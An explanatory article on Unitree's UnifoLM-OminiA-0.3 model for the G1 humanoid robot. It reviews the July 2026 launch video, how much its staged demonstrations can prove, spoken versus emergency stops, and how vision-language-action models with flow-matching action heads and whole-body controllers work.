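# UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3, Unitree's single model for humanoid robots that listen, see, reason and move

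## The July 2026 release and the terms needed to follow it

UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 (OminiA-0.3 for short) is an AI model for humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree Robotics. Unitree announced it on 20 July 2026 with a video in which its G1 robot does household and care chores in response to spoken requests. The model belongs to UnifoLM, a family of robot models that Unitree has been releasing since September 2025.

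A household robot has to turn speech into a task, find the right objects with its cameras, and walk, bend and grasp without falling over. A common design is a modular system, in which separate programs handle speech recognition, planning, navigation and movement. Unitree presents OminiA-0.3 as a single model for this work. Outsiders have little evidence for judging that description or the robot's performance, because the company has released little beyond a short statement and a video.

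### The announcement

The statement is a post on X, which RT en Español's *China presenta robots que pueden razonar, moverse y asistir a personas* (2026) reproduced two days later. Unitree headed it "Real-Time Omni-Modal Interaction Driven Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation". Whole-body mobile manipulation means handling objects while walking, bending and balancing. In the post, Unitree described "a single model handling diverse home-care and wellness tasks", with "omni-modal interactive understanding" and "fully autonomous, stable and disturbance-resistant execution".

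Chinese media carried the news the same day. The technology site IT Home (IT之家, 2026) published *宇树发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型，支持全模态交互理解* at 15:22, making the same claims in Chinese and naming the G1 as the robot. 王 (2026), writing for Beijing Business Today, qualified the claims with "reportedly" in *宇树科技发布UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型*. That caution seems right, since none of these reports adds a measurement.

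It is unclear from Unitree's post which of two things "single model" means. Read literally, Unitree's sentence means that the same network does different chores, such as tidying a cushion and loading a dishwasher. RT en Español attributes a larger claim to the company, that one architecture also replaces the separate systems for vision, language, navigation and body control. A robot could meet the narrower claim and still use a separate speech recogniser or balance controller.

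By calling the robot "fully autonomous", Unitree is claiming that nobody steered it remotely. Many humanoid demonstrations depend on teleoperation, in which a person out of shot controls the robot. "Disturbance-resistant" would normally mean that the robot carries on after a push, or after someone moves the object it is reaching for. Unitree gave no figures for how large a disturbance the robot can absorb or how much delay "real-time" allows.

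### The G1

Unitree is based in Hangzhou, and its founder and chairman is Wang Xingxing. China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026) covers his public forecasts about robot intelligence. Unitree released the G1 on 13 May 2024, according to Dezeen's *Unitree G1 Robot by Unitree*.

Unitree's product page lists the G1 as 1.32 metres tall, about the height of a nine-year-old, and about 35 kilograms with its battery, which lasts around two hours. The robot has a depth camera, a 3D LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser light), four microphones and a speaker. The basic version has 23 powered joints: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. Buyers of the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and development, can add two joints at the waist, two at each wrist and two three-fingered hands with seven joints each, for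 a total of 43.

The basic G1 costs $13,500 before tax and shipping, down from $16,000 in September 2025. The current price does not include working hands, and Unitree does not support customers' own software on the basic version. A G1 that picks up medicine boxes therefore needs more equipment and costs more than the advertised model. Unitree gives the price of the EDU version only on request.

The robot's arm can carry about 2 kilograms, or about 3 on the EDU version, which is enough for a plate or a cushion but far too little to support a person receiving care. Unitree also asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance" between the robot and people, which would be difficult at a bedside.

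An upgraded robot, the G1+, followed on 14 September 2026, eight weeks after the OminiA-0.3 announcement. It has a movable neck, a wider set of cameras and stronger shoulder and waist motors. *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 电科技, gives the robot's price as 95,000 yuan including tax.

### One instruction, from sound to joints

Suppose a cushion is lying on the living-room floor and someone tells the G1, "Put the cushion on the sofa."

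In a modular system, a speech program turns the sound into text. A planning program turns the text into steps (go to the cushion, pick it up, go to the sofa, put it down), a navigation program finds a path, and another program moves the arms. Each program passes on only its finished result, so if the speech program transcribes "cushion" as "cousin", the planning program has no recording to check.

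An omni-modal model processes several kinds of input in one network, in this case speech, images and text. In principle, a camera image of a cushion on the floor can help the network work out what a speaker said. The same network can also answer questions about what the cameras show, such as the cushion's colour. Unitree has not disclosed whether OminiA-0.3 processes audio directly or receives text from a speech recogniser.

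A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction in language and outputs commands that move a robot. Given the same image and request, the vision-language model behind an ordinary chatbot could reply in text that a cushion is to the left of the table, while a VLA would move the robot towards it. Most VLAs take the instruction as text, so a VLA need not be omni-modal.

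The backbone is the part of a VLA that interprets images and language. It is a large network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts, and it links the word "cushion" to one patch of the camera image and "the sofa" to another. Unitree's *UnifoLM-VLA-0* describes an earlier model, for which the company used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available vision-language model, as the backbone and trained it further on robot data. The further training is necessary because recognising a thing is a different skill from handling it. In an example from 电科技, a model may correctly identify a cup but misjudge how far it is from the table's edge, or from which side the arm can reach it without knocking over a bottle.

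The backbone outputs an internal representation, a long list of numbers that motors can't use. The action head converts it into movement commands, such as where the hand should go and how far the fingers should close on the cushion. It usually produces an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, all at once. The robot carries out the chunk while the model processes newer camera images and prepares the next one. Chunks make motion smoother, but if the speaker calls "stop" halfway through one, the robot halts at once only if the system can discard the remaining commands.

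Some robot models include a world model, which predicts how a scene will change. In the cushion example, it would predict that the cushion will be on the sofa and no longer on the floor. Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), the project page for the company's first such model, describes two uses for these predictions. Developers can use the world model as a simulator to produce artificial training data, or connect it to an action head so that its predictions help choose the next movement. A VLA can work without a world model, but research groups have been combining the two. *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model*, for example, describes a design that treats images, words and actions as one kind of sequence and adds world modelling in a later stage of training. Unitree has not disclosed whether OminiA-0.3 has a world model.

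The robot also has to stay upright while it moves. 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article about a later Unitree model, illustrates this with tidying sofa cushions, which involves the path of the arm, the opening and closing of the hand, and a lower body that adjusts its posture to suit both. When the G1 bends down and stretches out an arm, its weight shifts forward, and its legs and waist have to compensate within a fraction of a second. The whole-body controller is the fast control software that makes these adjustments, keeping the humanoid balanced while it carries out the commanded movements.

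*End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026) gives the speeds for one research set-up on a G1 with 29 joints, the version with the extra waist and wrist joints and no joints in the hands. A control policy, which is a trained network, sets a target angle for every joint 50 times a second. A simpler program then calculates the turning force for each motor 200 times a second, by this rule:

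turning force = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

Kp and Kd are fixed numbers that engineers choose. The Kp term pulls the joint towards its target, harder the further away it is, and the Kd term acts as a brake so that the joint does not overshoot. Each target lasts 20 milliseconds, during which the controller corrects the joint four times. A network with billions of parameters rarely runs that fast, so many humanoids have a small, fast controller underneath a large, slow model. If OminiA-0.3 has the same arrangement, the term "single model" covers everything above the controller but not the balancing, which other software handles.

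Generalization means success with objects, rooms or instructions that were not in the training data, such as doing all this with a different cushion in somebody else's living room. Wang told the World Robot Conference that robots will have their "ChatGPT moment" when they can complete 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings from one spoken or written instruction, according to 电科技. He says the industry has not reached that point. In October 2026 he thought it might be a year or two away, but he also told an audience in Shanghai that for large-scale use "both generalization and efficiency still need to be further improved", as quoted by China Daily.

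### What Unitree has published

For OminiA-0.3 the public material consists of the name, the post and the video. The rest of what an engineer would want is missing:

- No technical paper or project page describing the model has come to light.
- Unitree had released neither code nor weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) by August 2026, according to Humanoid.Guide's *UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3*, an entry in an online directory of humanoid robots. No later release has come to light either, though Unitree could add one to its public pages at any time.
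- The company has given no parameter count, so the model's size is unknown, as is whether it runs on the robot's own computer or on one elsewhere.
- It has not described the training data.
- It has published no success rates, which would require the number of attempts as well as the number of successes.

This is unusual for Unitree, whose open-source page offers simulators, control software, teleoperation programs and datasets for its robots. At the end of May 2026, seven weeks before the announcement, Unitree had five models and 64 datasets on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Unitree named the backbone of UnifoLM-VLA-0, said the model was trained on about 340 hours of real-robot data, and released the weights. OminiA-0.3's low version number may mean that the work is unfinished, but Unitree gave away the models it numbered 0.

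Several of the datasets record people teleoperating a G1 through whole-body chores. Judging by the datasets' names, these chores include picking up a pillow, picking up medicine, putting clothes into a basket and putting plates into a dishwasher. All four have close counterparts in the July video. Unitree may well have trained OminiA-0.3 on these or similar recordings, though it has not confirmed this. If it did, the video shows the robot repeating kinds of chores that its training covered, and is weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

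### The UnifoLM family

OminiA-0.3 came third among the main UnifoLM releases, and the later ones followed within two months.

| Model | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 | 15 September 2025 | World model that predicts the results of a robot's actions, for simulation and for choosing movements |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 30 January 2026 | VLA for handling objects with a humanoid |
| UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3 | 20 July 2026 | Home-care and wellness tasks on the G1, with spoken interaction |
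| UnifoLM-X2-1.0 | 7 September 2026 | Autonomous robot fighting |
| UnifoLM-ER-1 | 10 September 2026 | Reasoning about space and objects; the base for WLA-1.0 |
| UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 | 10 September 2026 | General model for tabletop and whole-body tasks |

The date for UnifoLM-VLA-0 is the day Unitree announced it. *宇树宣布开源VLA大模型UnifoLM-VLA-0* (青山, 2026) reported the announcement the same day. ITBear's *宇树科技UnifoLM-X2-1.0* (2026) calls UnifoLM-X2-1.0 a world-action model, which forecasts the next moments of a bout and picks the robot's moves from the forecast. As with OminiA-0.3, Unitree introduced it with a video, and 电科技 did not find it among the models that the company opened to the public that month.

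On 10 September Unitree declared WLA-1.0 completely open source, as 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026) reported. Four days later, according to 电科技, people could download the reasoning model, the backbone weights and some datasets, but the base weights of WLA-1.0 itself and the code for adapting it were still only planned for release.

Unitree has not explained how OminiA-0.3 relates to the September models. WLA-1.0 does some of the same chores on the same robot and could be its successor, or the two could come from separate projects with different backbones. 电科技 traces the company's technical path from WMA-0 through VLA-0 to WLA-1.0 without mentioning OminiA-0.3. Until Unitree documents a link, a test score for one of these other models is evidence of what the company can build, but only indirect evidence about the model in the July video.

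## What the launch video shows and what it cannot show

The video Unitree posted on 20 July is the only public evidence of OminiA-0.3 at work. Press accounts largely agree on which tasks the video shows but differ on details that affect how hard some of them are. None gives the number of cuts, the playback speed or the number of attempts behind each scene.

### The tasks

In one scene the robot picks up a cushion from the floor and puts it on the sofa, which requires language, vision, walking, grasping and balance. Balancing is harder than grasping here, because the cushion gives way under the fingers, doesn't break and can land ten centimetres off target without affecting the result.

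iXBT's *Робот Unitree G1 научился убирать вещи, загружать посудомойку и выполнять другие дела по дому* (2026), a Russian news item, describes several scattered cushions and a planned route to the sofa. RT en Español describes one cushion. Several cushions in different places would amount to several trials, so the number matters. The route planning is an inference, since a robot that had learned one fixed walk would look the same on film.

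According to IT之家, the robot also says that the cushion is white and that there are three boxes of medicine, one red, one blue and one yellow. Both answers require recognition and speech but no movement. Ordinary vision-language models have answered such questions for years, and three boxes of different colours are easy to count. In real care work, colour would be a poor guide to a box's contents because two drugs can come in similar packaging, and none of the accounts describes the robot reading a label.

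Next, the user asks for the blue box from the third level. The robot has to identify the box by both level and colour, then reach it without knocking over the boxes beside it. The accounts disagree about the furniture. ITBear's *宇树科技UnifoLM-OminiA-0.3模型发布，人形机器人G1实现感知行动闭环* (2026) describes a rack with several tiers and RT en Español describes a shelf, but Beijing Business Today reports that the robot pulls open a drawer. A drawer would make the task considerably harder. The robot could not see the boxes until it had opened the drawer, and it would have to pull the handle straight along the runners while keeping its balance.

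Clothes have no fixed shape, so a robot cannot learn one correct grip for them, but almost any grip will do and a laundry basket has a wide opening. RT en Español reports that the robot sorts the garments, which would add a decision about each item, whereas IT之家 mentions only that it puts them in the basket.

The dishwasher scene demands the most precision. A plate is thin, rigid and slippery, and it has to go in at an angle between prongs a few centimetres apart. If the hand is slightly out of position, the plate hits a prong, and the robot has to notice the contact and correct it. A practised movement could also place one plate well, so the scene does not establish ITBear's claim that the robot understands the structure of the dishwasher. No account mentions the robot opening the door, pulling out the rack or finding a space among dirty dishes.

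In the last scene, the robot adjusts the height of a hospital bed and stops when the user says "stop". It has to find and work the bed's control while still processing speech, which none of the other chores clearly requires. iXBT reports that the robot changed the height by hand, but doesn't specify whether it turned a crank or pressed a button. ITBear adds that force feedback kept the bed's movement smooth, but Unitree's statement doesn't mention this, and ITBear gives its source only as "the internet". No account mentions a person lying in the bed.

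### One model, full autonomy, resistance to disturbance

According to RT en Español, Unitree sees the single model as its main advance and accepts that other humanoids had already done many of the individual chores. The video cannot confirm that the robot uses a single model, because a G1 running separate programs could switch between them in no visible time and produce the same footage. Footage could count against the claim, for instance if the robot needed a restart between chores, but confirming it would take a technical description or the model's weights.

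The claim of full autonomy is more definite, and somebody who was in the room could confirm or refute it. Scepticism is reasonable, because a large share of household humanoid clips show teleoperation, according to *MindOn’s Demo Shows What’s Possible with the Unitree G1 Humanoid*, a blog post by the robot vendor RoboStore. Unitree has the means to teleoperate its robots. *the future of home robots is here* (2026), an anonymous blog post from before the launch, describes an earlier Unitree video in which a G1 washed dishes, tidied clothes and watered plants, and could copy an operator's body movements, act on its own or switch between the two.

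An anonymous blog is weak evidence, and this one concerns a different video. Nobody has produced signs of a hidden operator in the July video, and Unitree's description of it as "fully autonomous" would be hard to defend if an operator was involved. If the robot had help that viewers wouldn't expect, it was probably of a smaller kind. Staff may have placed the robot at a familiar starting point, arranged the objects, or chosen the chores in advance, and Unitree could still call the movements autonomous.

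Unitree seems to have said that the demonstration took place in test conditions, according to iXBT, which cites the Russian news agency TASS. iXBT adds that not every production robot has the same abilities and that complex actions need special software configuration and training. Gagadget's *Гуманоїд Unitree G1 тепер вміє прибирати у квартирі (але є нюанс)* (Тітаренко, 2026) makes the stronger claim that production G1s lack these skills out of the box and need long training in the specific scenarios to learn them. The two articles may rest on the same TASS report, so they are best treated as one source, and Unitree's original wording has not been found. If Gagadget's version is right, the robot was working without an operator on chores it had practised, perhaps in the same room.

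The evidence that the robot can resist disturbance is even weaker. None of the accounts describes anyone pushing the robot, moving an object as it reaches for it or talking over the user. ITBear treats the halt at "stop" as proof of resistance to interference, but the robot should obey that command rather than resist it. A household robot has to ignore "stop" from a television and obey it from the person in bed, and a good test would include both cases.

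How well a network copes with a shove or a displaced plate depends on its training and on the balance controller. The directory Humanoid.Guide argues that the robot keeps working through unexpected events because every skill runs through the same model, but this doesn't follow, because one network can be as fragile as several. The directory also gives OminiA-0.3 a "brain score" of 8 out of 10 without reporting a test.

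### Checking the footage

A viewer can check some of this by pausing the video, including whether the cushion ends up on the sofa and whether the robot's answer about the boxes is right. Cuts are usually visible as a jump in the position of the camera, the shadows or the objects. Cuts between the spoken request and the finished chore matter most, because an unbroken scene shows that the robot completed the whole sequence at least once.

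Falling objects give away the playback speed. A garment that drops 30 centimetres into a basket takes about a quarter of a second, by the usual formula for free fall:

time = √(2 × height ÷ 9.81) = √(0.6 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.25 seconds

At 30 frames a second, the fall takes seven or eight frames, or only about four if an editor has doubled the speed. Air resistance slows a loose shirt somewhat, so viewers can use this method to detect a film running at two or three times normal speed, but not one running 10 percent fast. The pitch and rhythm of the user's voice are a less reliable clue, because an editor can add sound afterwards.

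The finished video doesn't show how many attempts failed. It also may not reveal whether a skilled operator was helping the robot from off camera, so viewers have to rely on Unitree's word about remote help.

The roboticist Chris Paxton called the integration in the video impressive but noted signs of staging, such as the same drawer each time. His praise seems fair, since many robot demonstrations show either conversation or handling, and here one robot listens, answers, walks, bends and grasps. The repeated drawer matters because a model trained on many recordings of one drawer can learn where its handle is and how far to pull without learning how to open drawers in general. Testing the robot on a different drawer, with a knob instead of a bar or a stiffer runner, would show which it had learned.

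Staging in this sense does not mean the video was faked, since film crews and research laboratories both arrange their sets. Unitree's reported remark about test conditions is consistent with what Paxton saw. No other named roboticist is known to have published a detailed assessment of the video, and there is no sign that Unitree has replied to Paxton.

### How much one success proves

Even if every scene is exactly what it appears to be, each shows a robot succeeding once or a few times. The arithmetic of how little this establishes is simple. Suppose the robot succeeds at a chore with probability p, and that one attempt does not affect the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. A low p makes a long run of successes unlikely. At 95 percent confidence, the convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5 percent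 of the time. Setting pⁿ = 0.05 gives the boundary:

lowest success rate not ruled out = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row, with no failures | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 5% |
| 3 | above 37% |
| 10 | above 74% |
| 14 | above 80% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

One success therefore rules out only success rates below 5 percent, so the true rate could be 10 percent or 99 percent. Ten successes in ten attempts are much better evidence, but the robot could still fail one time in four. The row for 14 successes corresponds to 80 percent of tasks, which is one of the two parts of Wang Xingxing's threshold for a "ChatGPT moment". Those successes would count toward the threshold only if somebody picked the tasks at random.

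All these figures assume that the attempts are a random sample, but a company can choose which attempts to show. Suppose a robot completes a chore 20 percent of the time and the crew films ten attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so the crew will very probably get a good clip of a robot that usually fails. If viewers know only that at least one attempt in ten worked, the lowest success rate they can't rule out drops from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. If they don't know the number of attempts, they can conclude only that success is possible.

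One long take without cuts would also have been much stronger evidence than the same chores in separate scenes. Suppose the robot gets each of the eight items in the video (the cushion, its colour, the boxes, the blue box, the clothes, the plate, the bed and the halt) right 60 percent of the time. A crew that films them separately would need about 13 attempts on average to collect eight good clips, while a crew that films all eight in one unbroken run would succeed about once in 60 runs.

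The same multiplication applies within a chore. Moving the cushion takes roughly ten steps: hearing the request, interpreting it, finding the cushion, walking to it, bending, gripping, straightening up, walking to the sofa, placing the cushion and letting go. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, all ten succeed about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the chore to work nine times out of ten, each step has to succeed about 99 percent of the time.

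This calculation underestimates a robot that can recover from mistakes. If the robot notices every failed step and gets one more try with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the full chore about 98 percent. Retrying may therefore help more than a slightly better grip, but it works only when the failure is reversible. A robot can pick up a dropped cushion and go on, but a broken plate ends the chore. None of the accounts describes the robot making a mistake and correcting it, though showing this would have made the video more informative, if less polished.

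### The spoken "stop" and an emergency stop

The most interesting moment in the video is the halt during the bed adjustment, when the robot takes in a new instruction in the middle of an action. RT en Español reports that it stopped at once without completing the movement, though Unitree has given no figure for the delay. By the standards that apply to such machines, the halt is a convenience, although ITBear calls it a safety guarantee for medical care.

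ISO 13482, the 2014 international safety standard for personal care robots, covers robots that move around a home to fetch and handle things. It distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which the robot's safety system triggers, for example when a sensor detects somebody too close. For the emergency stop it draws on ISO 13850, a general machinery standard, which requires that a single human action, typically pressing a red button, be enough to stop the machine. The stop has to work at all times and override every other function. After an emergency stop, the machine has to stay stopped until a person resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not start it moving again.

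A spoken "stop" is less reliable than an emergency stop. The microphones have to pick up the word over the noise of the room, software has to recognise it, the model has to apply it to the current action, and the system has to discard any movement commands still waiting. Recognition might fail if a person's speech is slurred after a stroke. The more fundamental problem is that if the model has crashed or misread the scene, the user is relying on the faulty software to halt itself, whereas an emergency stop works without the model.

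The standards also require an emergency stop to end with the motors losing power, either immediately or after a controlled halt. According to ITBear, the robot in the video stopped and held its position, so its motors were presumably still powered, and another instruction, or a misheard one, could have set it moving again. But cutting the power immediately would make the 35-kilogram humanoid collapse, possibly onto the person in the bed. It is safer for the robot to let go and step back or crouch before the power is cut, and designers have to make that sequence work even when the main model fails.

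The bed adds another hazard. Many electric hospital beds move for as long as someone holds down a button, so if the robot freezes with its finger on the button, the bed keeps moving. To respond correctly to "stop", the robot must then move to lift its finger. It is unclear from the accounts whether the bed in the video had this type of control.

The two kinds of stop differ even more in reliability. ISO 13850 requires at least performance level c, which means no more than about three dangerous failures in a million hours of operation. Engineers establish such figures by analysing simple, well-understood parts, because testing alone would take far too long. The video shows one successful spoken "stop", but it would take about 3,000 in a row to show that the command works even 99.9 percent of the time.

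Unitree does not appear to rely on voice commands for safety either. It tells G1 owners to keep their distance. TechRadar's *This kickboxing robot is just $6,000 and could be the humanoid breakthrough* quotes a similar warning for the R1, a cheaper Unitree humanoid, and a notice that the industry is "in the early stages of exploration". Notebookcheck reports that Unitree aims to start selling a general-purpose humanoid within three years and expects elder care and household work to follow industrial uses, once generalization, reliability and safety have matured.

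## The architecture: what Unitree has disclosed and how such models work

Unitree's post describes the design of OminiA-0.3 only as "a single model" with real-time, omni-modal interaction. Besides the model's size and whether it runs on the robot or on a remote computer, three basic facts about the design are missing:

- **Backbone:** which pretrained network OminiA-0.3 starts from, and whether that network takes in sound as well as images.
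- **Action head:** how the model produces movement commands, and in what form.
- **Control rate:** how often the model issues new commands.

For UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, seven weeks later, Unitree did disclose such details: 6 billion parameters and a reasoning model trained from Qwen3-VL-4B, as 智东西 reported.

Other groups have published designs for the same robot, and these narrow down how OminiA-0.3 might work. NVIDIA (2026) tested GR00T N1.7, an open VLA with 3 billion parameters, on the G1 and two other robots. *TANGO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA that walks a G1 through cluttered rooms. *UniAct* (2025) presents a system, built mainly at Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, that turns text, music or a path into whole-body movement.

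| | OminiA-0.3 | GR00T N1.7 | TANGO | UniAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the instruction | Speech | Text | Text | Text, music or a path |
| Backbone | Not disclosed | Cosmos-Reason2-2B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Movement commands | Not disclosed | Continuous values from flow matching | Continuous values from flow matching | Discrete motion tokens |
| Separate whole-body controller | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
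| Where the large model runs | Not disclosed | Server or robot-sized board | Server | Server |
| Handles objects | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the three published systems takes spoken instructions, and only GR00T N1.7 handles objects. They can explain parts of what the July video shows, but none explains all of it.

### Three meanings of "a single model"

In the most ambitious sense, a single model is one network that takes in sound and images and outputs commands for every joint, including the movements that keep the robot upright. Such a network would have to run as fast as a balance controller. Some smaller systems already go from text to joint movement in one step. *UniAct* reports simulated tests of two of them, LangWBC and UH-1, which carried out 58 and 51 percent of text instructions without falling or straying far from them. UniAct, which has a separate controller, managed 83 percent.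 This is weak evidence against the one-step approach, because UniAct's developers ran the comparison themselves and the systems also differ in other ways.

A second possibility is one large network above a separate whole-body controller. All three systems in the table work this way, though their developers still use words like "unified". Li and colleagues say TANGO avoids "the need for separate navigation and control modules", but it relies on an off-the-shelf motion tracker for balance.

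The third possibility is that ordinary software calls a single set of weights in several roles and decides which role comes next. The program might first call the model to split a request into steps, then to walk the robot to the shelf, and then to grasp the box. If the box falls, the robot will go back and pick it up only if the programmers provided for that or the model can trigger another attempt.

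Unitree's other announcements suggest that "single" means one model handles many tasks, not that the model has only one module. For UnifoLM-VLA-0, Unitree reported twelve tasks with "a single policy checkpoint", meaning one saved set of weights. The phrase 单模型统筹, roughly "one model coordinates", appears in both the July announcement and 凤凰网科技's report on UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, where it refers to 64 tasks. If so, Unitree claimed in July only that the same weights did every chore, which could be true of all three designs. A large network above a separate controller seems the most likely design for OminiA-0.3, since it is the usual arrangement on the G1.

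### From a spoken request to a spoken reply

When the user in the July video asks for the blue medicine box, the first step is to turn the sound into numbers that a network can use. An audio encoder cuts the recording into short slices, measures the strength of different pitches in each slice, and turns the result into a vector (a list of numbers). *UniAct* processes music in a similar way, computing 35 numbers 30 times a second to describe loudness, timbre, notes and beats.

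An omni-modal model passes the sound vectors to the backbone, so it can retain information such as hesitation or emphasis. GR00T N1.7 accepts instructions only as text, so a robot that uses it needs a separate speech recogniser. Either approach could produce the behaviour in the video, and Unitree has not disclosed which one OminiA-0.3 uses.

A suitable omni-modal backbone existed before July 2026. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes one model for text, images, sound and video that matches Qwen's specialised models of the same size. If that also holds for robots, adding hearing need not make the model worse at seeing. Unitree built at least two other UnifoLM models on Qwen networks, so Qwen3-Omni would be a natural choice, but there is no direct evidence that the company used it.

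The image encoder divides each camera picture into patches and turns these into vectors too. A single picture is often not enough, because the shelf may leave the camera's view when the robot turns or bends. Li and colleagues therefore also give TANGO a sample of earlier pictures, which includes more of the recent ones and shows them in finer detail. They stack the views from a forward-facing and a downward-facing camera into one frame, which shows both the room and the floor near the robot's feet. It is unknown how many camera views OminiA-0.3 uses, or whether it also uses earlier pictures.

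The backbone combines the vectors from the request and the pictures, and passes the result to the parts that produce speech and movement. According to NVIDIA, the backbone of GR00T N1.7 also breaks a long task into subtasks. OminiA-0.3 needs some way to do this too, either inside the network or in a program around it, but Unitree has not described one.

To answer users aloud, Qwen3-Omni uses two linked parts, a "Thinker" that interprets the input and reasons about it, and a "Talker" that produces the speech. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot added a third part, an "Actor" that controls gestures and facial expressions, in its model WITA-Omni, which 钟钧渤 (2026) describes for the technology site IT168 in *智元全模态大模型登顶全球榜首，具身智能交互能力首次超越通用大厂*. The Actor receives the Talker's internal representation of the sound as well as the Thinker's output, so a gesture can fall on a stressed word. Tasks such as loading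 a dishwasher are much harder than gesturing in time with speech, and the article does not report that WITA-Omni handles objects.

TANGO suggests a simpler solution. Li and colleagues added a text branch to the backbone and trained it to answer questions about videos while training the robot to navigate. They did this to preserve the backbone's general knowledge, but an ordinary speech synthesiser could read such answers aloud.

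Unitree has not disclosed how OminiA-0.3 produces its voice. Even if speech and movement come from one backbone, they are separate outputs and can disagree. A robot could say "blue" while reaching for the red box unless its training penalised the mismatch.

### How a flow-matching action head produces movement

The next step is to turn the backbone's output into an action chunk. GR00T N1.7 and TANGO both do this by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and, over several steps, changes them into a usable movement. Unitree has not disclosed whether OminiA-0.3 does the same.

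Flow matching starts from random numbers, rather than predicting the chunk directly, because there is often more than one good movement. Suppose the arm passes to the left of a bottle in half the demonstrations and to the right in the other half. A network trained to make the smallest average error will tend to predict a path down the middle, into the bottle. With flow matching, some random starting points lead to the left-hand path and others to the right-hand one.

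The training uses the following quantities:

- **A** is a true action chunk from a demonstration, for example 16 successive sets of joint targets.
- **ε** (epsilon) is a chunk of the same shape, filled with random noise.
- **τ** (tau) is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions of noise and true action.
- **A_τ** is the resulting mixture.
- **o** is what the model knows about the situation: the backbone's representation of the images and the request, plus the robot's current joint angles.
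- **v_θ** is the action head, a network with adjustable weights θ (theta).

The first step is to mix the true chunk with noise:

A_τ = (1 − τ) × ε + τ × A

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the true chunk. The direction from the noise to the action is A − ε. The network sees only the mixture, τ and o, and has to predict that direction. Training adjusts θ to reduce the error:

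loss = average of ‖v_θ(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

The squared double bars mean that the differences are squared and summed over every number in the chunk. The average is over many demonstrations, noise samples and values of τ. A developer's model card, *GR00T N1.7: bimanual YAM fine-tune on MolmoAct2 data*, gives the same kind of objective for a two-armed robot. The developer trained only the action head and the layer connecting it to the backbone, leaving the language and vision networks unchanged.

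When the robot is working, there is no true chunk to mix in. The action head starts from noise alone, at τ = 0, and takes K equal steps:

new chunk = current chunk + (1/K) × v_θ(current chunk, τ, o)

τ rises by 1/K after each step, and the chunk is ready when τ reaches 1. For example, if the correct target for a single joint is 0.8 radians and the noise is −0.4, the direction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. With K = 4, each step adds 0.3, so the value goes from −0.4 to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.8.

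This example assumes that the network predicts the direction perfectly at every step. In practice, the first prediction points between the left-hand and right-hand paths, because pure noise is compatible with both. One large step in that direction would end at the bottle. After a small step, the mixture is usually closer to one path, and the next prediction can point towards it.

More steps make the result more accurate but take longer, because the action head runs once per step. NVIDIA reports GR00T N1.7's speed at four steps. Physical Intelligence's older VLA, π0, uses ten, according to Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Fiatlux*.

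### Who moves the legs: GR00T N1.7 and its controller

*Fiatlux* is a simulated test in which a G1 has to climb a ladder and change a light bulb. Bushuyeu and colleagues paired GR00T N1.7, a VLA, with an NVIDIA whole-body controller. GR00T sends navigation, height and torso commands to the controller, which turns them into leg and waist movements 50 times a second. GR00T sends its arm targets directly to the arm joints.

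On a G1 with 29 joints, the controller therefore moves 15 (twelve in the legs and three at the waist), and the VLA moves the 14 in the arms. To fetch the medicine box, the VLA might command a slow walk forward, then a slight lean, while it moves one arm towards the shelf. The controller determines where the feet land and compensates for the VLA's arm movements, without any information about the medicine box.

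The controller needs a far smaller network. One of NVIDIA's walking controllers has 470,578 parameters, over 6,000 times fewer than GR00T N1.7, according to *GR00T Locomotion Policy Architecture*. Its input is six recent snapshots of the robot's state, each containing 86 numbers.

The VLA partly depends on the controller. NVIDIA advises developers to choose the controller before they record demonstrations, because the controller helps produce the joint targets that the VLA learns from. A different controller would produce different training data for the same motion. If Unitree trained OminiA-0.3 this way, replacing the controller later could make the "single model" perform worse even if its weights stayed the same.

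Li and colleagues object that dividing the body like this limits coordination. A robot squeezing through a narrow gap has to turn its torso, tuck in its arms and change its steps together, and a VLA that sends only a walking command can't plan that. TANGO instead outputs the body's orientation and the angles for all 29 joints, and a motion tracker called SONIC follows them as closely as balance allows. NVIDIA's *GR00T-WholeBodyControl Documentation* describes SONIC as a single policy that learned natural movement from large amounts of human motion data.

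GR00T N1.7 can also work with SONIC. In an independent developer's version, the VLA outputs a code of 64 numbers, which SONIC decodes into whole-body movement. The developer writes in the model card, *GR00T-N1.7 × GEAR-SONIC*, "The balance is the WBC's, not this model's" (WBC stands for whole-body controller). The same may be true of the G1 in the July video. If OminiA-0.3 has a similar controller underneath, the word "stable" in Unitree's post may describe that controller more than the new model.

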